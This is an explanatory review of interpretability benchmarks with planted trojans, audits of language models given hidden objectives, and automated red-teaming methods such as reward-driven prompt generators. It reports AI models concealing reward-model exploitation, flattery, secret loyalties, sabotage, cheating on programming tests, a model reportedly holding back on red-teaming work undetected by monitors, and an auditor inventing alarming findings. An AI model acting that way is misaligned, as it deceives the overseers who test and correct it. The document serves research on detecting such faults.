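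The benchmark is easier than real debugging in several ways. Planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, as Casper and colleagues acknowledged, although the natural feature trojans worked less than half the time. The team also chose triggers that members of the public would recognise, while a real fault may depend on something nobody can see or name. The tools were also given the wrong label that each trojan causes and, for trojans that affect only one class, that class as well. Without this information, an engineer who suspected a fault somewhere in a network with 1,000 classes would have almost a million pairs of classes to check.

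Multiple-choice questions can also make a useless picture look informative. TABOR's pictures for the style trojans were essentially noise, but the team suspected that the noise happened to resemble the right answer more than the alternatives.

For these reasons, the benchmark is more useful for identifying weak tools than for confirming that a tool is good. Casper and his co-authors, however, doubted that failing it was strong evidence against a tool. Their doubt is fair for tools with other purposes, but if a tool is meant to find unknown faults, failing an easier version of that task is a bad sign.

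The ranking of the top tools is less certain, because the people who planted the trojans had also invented three of the four best tools. They knew every trigger while developing and tuning their methods. But they also planted another four natural feature trojans and kept the triggers secret so outsiders could try to find them.

### The 2024 competition

Casper's team ran a public competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants could try to identify the secret trojans by any method, or submit pictures or captions for the original twelve, which the organisers tested on a new group of 100 people. The record to beat in the survey was 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the official ranking.

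| Entry | Method | Place in the survey | Secret trojans found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Improved version of Casper's retrained generator | 1st, with a new record | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Reconstructs a trigger, captions it and redraws it with an image generator | 2nd | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | Measures how strongly an answer responds to a concept given as a word | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
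| Tagade and Rumbelow | Feature visualization with few assumptions about what images look like | 4th | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen | SNAFUE | – | 1 of 4 |

The secret trojans are the more convincing test, because the entrants had to identify the triggers without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two teams found all four using quite different methods, which is good evidence that tools can lead experts to unknown faults of this kind. SNAFUE's poor result suggests that its earlier success owed something to its inventors' skill or to the format of the survey. For a trojan that made the model answer "punching bag", it led Nguyen to guess boxing gloves, which are related to that answer but not to the trigger.

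Both teams that found everything compared the faulty network with a clean one. Nicolson, for instance, looked for concepts that affected the faulty network but not an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Someone investigating a fault that arose naturally may have no clean copy for comparison. Casper and colleagues concluded that several methods could now reveal patch and natural feature trojans, but that style trojans remained hard to find.

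### Known answers in language models

The competition report proposed similar tests for language models. In April 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. One part tests whether tools can find a circuit, meaning the components and connections that a network uses for a task. The team trained one small network to identify the indirect object of a sentence through a circuit they had specified, so they knew which connections a tool should find. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the connections, the best tool scored 0.81 and a random ranking scored 0.44. A method that tests the connections one by one scored 0.28, perhaps partly because the team ran this slow method on fewer examples.

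Ordinary language models come with no such answer key. For these, Mueller and colleagues check whether a proposed circuit *C* behaves like the whole network *N*:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* measures how strongly the network prefers one answer to another, and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. When *f* is 1, the circuit alone reproduces the network's preference. The benchmark calculates *f* for circuits of many sizes, so a tool cannot do well just by including most of the network.

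The other part of MIB tests claims about what particular features represent. Suppose a researcher thinks certain features store the 1 carried in 17 + 25. If they do, replacing their values with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method located the carried digit reliably. Results were better on easy science questions, where the features were supposed to store the position of the correct option. In Google's Gemma 2 model, a method trained to find features for that specific variable produced the predicted answer in 76% of swaps, averaged over the model's layers, compared with 63% for individual neurons and 54% for sparse autoencoder features. However, this method requires the researcher to already know what to look for, which nobody does when a fault is hidden.

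Later that year, three teams entered eight methods in a contest on the circuit half of the benchmark. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that combining several methods worked well, as it had with Casper's trojans. But they list no score for any of the new methods on the network with the known circuit.

### Auditing models with hidden objectives

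In 2025 Anthropic's researchers planted a hidden objective in a language model. They trained it to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people investigated the model and three found the objective. People cannot repeat the investigation once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

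Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Two prompting tricks had drawn information about the biases from the original in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they almost never worked on the copy. The team found a sparse autoencoder feature in the copy that became active whenever the model showed one of its biases, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. The feature also responded to chemistry, and the researchers, who already knew the objective, could not say whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't.

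A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), measured how much such tools help. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in 56 models trained not to confess them. An AI agent questioned each model using one tool at a time, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the chat format.

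Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. In their best case, a model with a bias against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, while the plain-text method succeeded in 15. The interpretability tools therefore failed the engineer's standard, which is that a tool should beat its rivals. The agent was partly at fault. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

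The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The plain-text method succeeded up to 86.6% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, perhaps because it prompted them to write similar documents. On models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model's weights before and after the planting and finds that the change in behaviour is concentrated in a few directions, which is a reason to take this warning seriously.

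Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. Anthropic has since run a blind audit that can measure this, because it included two ordinary models along with three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company.

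## Red-teaming a language model without a ready-made detector of failures

A company about to release a language model has no planted faults to check its guesses against, and may have only a rough idea of what a failure would look like. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to red-team a model under these conditions.

### The filtering argument

Automated red-teaming needs a way to decide whether an output counts as a failure. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) assumed that the red team already had one. They used a language model to write questions for a DeepMind chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Of the first half a million questions, 18,444 (about 3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

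They then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely the more reward they earn. The reward came from the classifier's score for the chatbot's reply. In the run with the loosest constraints, over 40% of questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". This repetition of one successful pattern is called mode collapse, and it can leave a red team with thousands of examples of a single fault.

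Casper and colleagues' more basic objection was that a developer who already has a classifier for offensive text has simpler options than searching for the questions that provoke it. The developer can use the classifier to delete such text from the training data, or to block it before a user sees it. Casper was holding red-teaming to the standard he had set for interpretability tools, which have to beat the easy alternatives. He and his colleagues thought real red-teaming was more like looking for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles".

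Red-teaming with a poor classifier misses the same failures as filtering with it, so the classifier's weakness is not a reason to choose the older approach over filtering. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives a better reason. A developer who filters outputs may have to generate several before one passes, which is expensive, and sometimes none will. Hong and colleagues would rather find the troublesome prompts before release and retrain the model. A stock refusal would avoid the expense, but users would get no answer to questions that a better model could handle.

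Filters on outputs are also little help once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer no longer controls how people run it. In a 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues describe 16 open problems in making open-weight models safer, from choosing the training data to tracking how modified copies spread. Filtering the training data, the other half of the 2023 argument, still looks promising for these models. So far it seems to work better for keeping whole fields of technical knowledge out of a model than for preventing simple tendencies such as toxicity.

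### Three steps

The explore step collects a varied sample of the model's outputs for people to read. Casper and colleagues generate many sentences and record the activity in the model's last layer at the end of each one. They sort the sentences into clusters with similar activity and draw some from every cluster, so that common kinds of output do not crowd out rare ones.

In the establish step, people read the sample, decide what labels they need and apply them. The team then trains five classifiers on the labeled sentences, adding paraphrases of sentences with rarer labels to balance the data.

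The exploit step trains a small language model to write prompts. The target model continues each prompt, the classifiers score the continuation, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring prompts more common. The reward for prompt *i* has two parts, which in simplified form are

*r*ᵢ = *c*(*y*ᵢ) + λ · average over *j* of [1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)]

Here *c*(*y*ᵢ) is the classifiers' confidence that the continuation *y*ᵢ is a failure. The second part measures how far the prompt is from the others in the same batch. Each *e* is the list of numbers the target model uses to represent a prompt, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The weight λ sets how heavily variety counts.

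Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 with the classifiers and ten very different prompts score 0.8 each. If only the classifiers' score counts, the best policy is to write the first prompt every time. The second part of the reward adds a bonus for variety, which a batch of identical prompts doesn't earn. If the bonus is 0.3 per prompt, the ten varied prompts are worth 1.1 each, more than the 0.9 for repeating the first.

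The exploit step tests the classifiers from the establish step as well as the target model, because a generator trained to maximise the classifiers' score will also tend to find text that they score wrongly. Otherwise, the exploit step may look redundant by the paper's own reasoning, since the developer could already use the classifiers as a filter, a use that Casper and colleagues list.

### Toxic text from GPT-2

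Casper and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2-xl, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used an existing toxicity classifier instead of human labellers, which made scoring the results inexpensive but meant that they did not really start from scratch. They sampled 80,000 sentences, of which less than 1% were toxic. The classifiers they trained recognised 76% of the toxic sentences held back for validation.

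The stand-in classifier labeled 31% of GPT-2-xl's outputs as toxic when the model was given prompts from the trained generators, averaged over two runs. The team used a low threshold, counting a sentence as toxic if the classifier gave it at least a 10% probability of being toxic.

Without the diversity term, the generator did little but repeat two common words, and none of the resulting outputs counted as toxic. It had collapsed onto prompts that did not work, perhaps because the trained classifiers wrongly rewarded them. Mode collapse alone does not explain the lack of toxic outputs, since a generator that repeats one successful prompt should keep succeeding.

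### False statements from GPT-3

In the main experiment, the team tried to get a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to make false statements. They asked the model for random, weird or amazing facts and discarded sentences that did not look like factual claims. Outsiders had no access to the model's internal activity, so the team used a separate text encoder for the clustering. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model's internals help with exploration. The team also did not report a comparison with plain random sampling.

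After reading the outputs, the team concluded that they needed a third label besides "true" and "false". They paid workers to label 20,000 statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, and published them as the CommonClaim dataset. "Neither" covers opinions, vague remarks and facts that most people would not know. The labels record what people believe, so the myth that camels store water in their humps is labeled true.

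Two people labelled each statement, and they agreed 60.5% of the time. Random labelling in the same proportions would have produced agreement between 39% and 47% of the time. On 27.7% of statements, one person chose "neither" and the other did not, and on 11.7% one chose "true" and the other "false". The team put these direct contradictions in the "neither" category, and they make up about two-thirds of it. The final labels were 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither.

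The team trained classifiers on these labels and ran the attack. They then repeated it with classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 true and false claims, and with classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels for the CommonClaim statements.

| Source of the labels | False statements recognised in validation | Outputs classed as false before the attack | Outputs classed as false under attack | What the outputs were like |
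|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (CommonClaim) | 44% | 30% | 74% | Mostly about American politics, often garbled |
| CREAK | 75% | 61% | 95% | Toxic or violent text, with no noticeable tendency to be false |
| ChatGPT | 63% | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or code-like nonsense |

Casper and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the "neither" label. A classifier trained on CREAK can only label text true or false, so a generator can be rewarded for text that makes no claim. With the third label, the classifier can label such text "neither" instead.

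It cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT used the same three labels on the same statements and the attack still produced nonsense. ChatGPT agreed with the human labels only 54% of the time, and it marked as false only about a quarter of the statements that people had marked false. Casper and colleagues concluded that human labels were essential, but they did not establish why ChatGPT's labels were so easy to exploit. ChatGPT may have relied on more superficial features, as the classifiers predicted its "false" and "neither" labels more accurately than the human ones.

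### What the 74% measures

The share of outputs classified as false rose sharply in all three runs, including the two that failed. This shows that the generator learned to raise the classifiers' score, as the team had trained it to do. Casper and colleagues told the successful run from the failed ones by reading examples. They had paid people to label 20,000 statements but reported no human labels for the attack's outputs. A few hundred would have settled whether each run had succeeded.

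Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how a judge's errors distort a success rate. If α is the true share of successes, the judge will on average report

(hit rate × α) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − α))

In validation, the CommonClaim classifiers recognised 44% of false statements, and misjudged 81% of the "neither" statements and 10% of the true ones. At those error rates, they would have flagged only 44% of the attack's outputs even if every output had been false. They could have flagged 74% only if most outputs were neither true nor false and the classifiers mistook nearly all of those for falsehoods. In that case, at most about a fifth of the outputs were really false.

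The error rates probably changed during the attack, so the estimate of a fifth is no more reliable than 74%. Casper and colleagues argued that the classifiers had generalised well, because the attack converged on political subjects and drew out text resembling misinformation even though the classifiers' training data contained almost no politics. Of the statements that people had marked false, none mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats. A less flattering reading is that classifiers are least reliable on subjects they have hardly seen, and an optimiser will find those subjects. The paper's randomly chosen examples partly support this reading, since many are scraps of political news too incoherent to be true or false.

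Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that measures how often a model fails from red-teaming that shows it can fail in some way. The GPT-3 experiment is better evidence that the model can fail than of how often it does. It is also good evidence that classifiers built from ready-made data can be badly fooled.

### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

The evidence for the diversity term is stronger. In the GPT-3 experiment, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical when the term was left out. The prompts varied when it was included, though both runs ended up producing prompts about American politics, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some mode collapse remained.

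The term compares a prompt only with others in its batch, so a generator could satisfy it by writing the same varied batch every time. Hong and colleagues, also at MIT, instead rewarded prompts for differing from everything the generator had written before. Their prompts were more varied than those from Casper's method and drew at least as many toxic responses. The comparison may not be exact, because Hong and colleagues describe Casper's term as rewarding variety in the target's responses, whereas his paper applies it to the prompts.

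Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from a version of Llama 2 that had scored 0% on an earlier test. One response they show merely insists that college football is not a real activity. This is absurd but hardly toxic, which suggests that their classifier also made mistakes.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced variety earlier in the process in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A language model first writes a long list of different goals, each with a question for judging whether an attack has achieved it. The attacker then earns a reward for achieving its goal in a style it has not tried before. This removes the need for one classifier that covers everything and for the human labelling that Casper considered essential. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*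 (2026) similarly uses a language model as the judge and handles goals absent from training. Both methods still need a person or a model to specify the goal.

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) changed the target as well. They observed that attackers rewarded for variety still kept exploiting a few easy weaknesses. Their method periodically retrains the target to resist the attacks found so far, so that those attacks stop working, and then restarts the attacker from scratch. When each attacker was tested against a model trained to resist the other's prompts, the new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time and the best earlier one 0.07%.

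Mode collapse persists despite two recent remedies. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) found that noisy rewards make it worse, and they added a safeguard against gibberish prompts, which Casper's generators also produced. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained strong attackers with a newer form of reinforcement learning, but found that the attacks still became less varied.

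Attackers have become much more effective. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), a model trained for red-teaming now has a substantially higher success rate than human red-teamers. But an automated red team may find little because the model is holding back. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

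### Red-teaming as reassurance

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six exercises at AI companies and a public event. They found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, how to judge its success or what to publish afterwards. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but that offering it as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". Some human testers also showed a version of mode collapse when time was short. They kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to provoke, so more difficult risks may have gone untested.

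*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red-teaming can miss important classes of risk, and that its results depend heavily on who takes part and what instructions they receive. Casper's method partly addresses these criticisms, because its explore step makes people look at what the model does before they decide what to search for. It cannot help with harms that can't be seen in a single output, such as those that depend on who uses the system and for what.

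### Audits with a broad brief

By 2025, AI agents could do much of the exploring. In October that year, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one model audits another. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. The auditor then talks to the target model, invents tools for it to use, and rewinds the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript. In tests of 14 leading models with 111 such instructions, Petri elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse.

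Petri searches more widely than a toxicity classifier can, but it still starts with some idea of failure. Its judge uses fixed criteria, and *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri as testing hypotheses that researchers specify. Its range depends partly on how many situations people think of. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with over 170.

The problem with the CREAK classifier also came up in Rosu and Wang's *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They first rewarded an auditor according to how concerning its findings looked, and it learned to make up alarming ones. They got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when half of the training used ordinary models with nothing to find. Including these models served a similar purpose to Casper's "neither" label, because the auditor had to learn when to report no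 fault. A small Claude model trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms.

In Anthropic's blind audit, a human auditor working with an AI agent put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteur models and below 50% for each of the two ordinary ones. However, the saboteurs did not try to hide, and two ordinary models are far too few to estimate how often such an audit would flag a harmless model as a saboteur.

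Other researchers have tried to avoid searching through prompts. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for unusual behaviour using a model's weights and a large sample of ordinary conversations. Like Casper's explore step, it can only reveal behaviour that occurs in its sample, so it will miss a trojan whose trigger never appears there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, in controlled settings, retraining a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can make hidden behaviours surface without their triggers. The examples need not closely resemble the behaviour. Nobody has yet properly compared the method with other ways of auditing a model.
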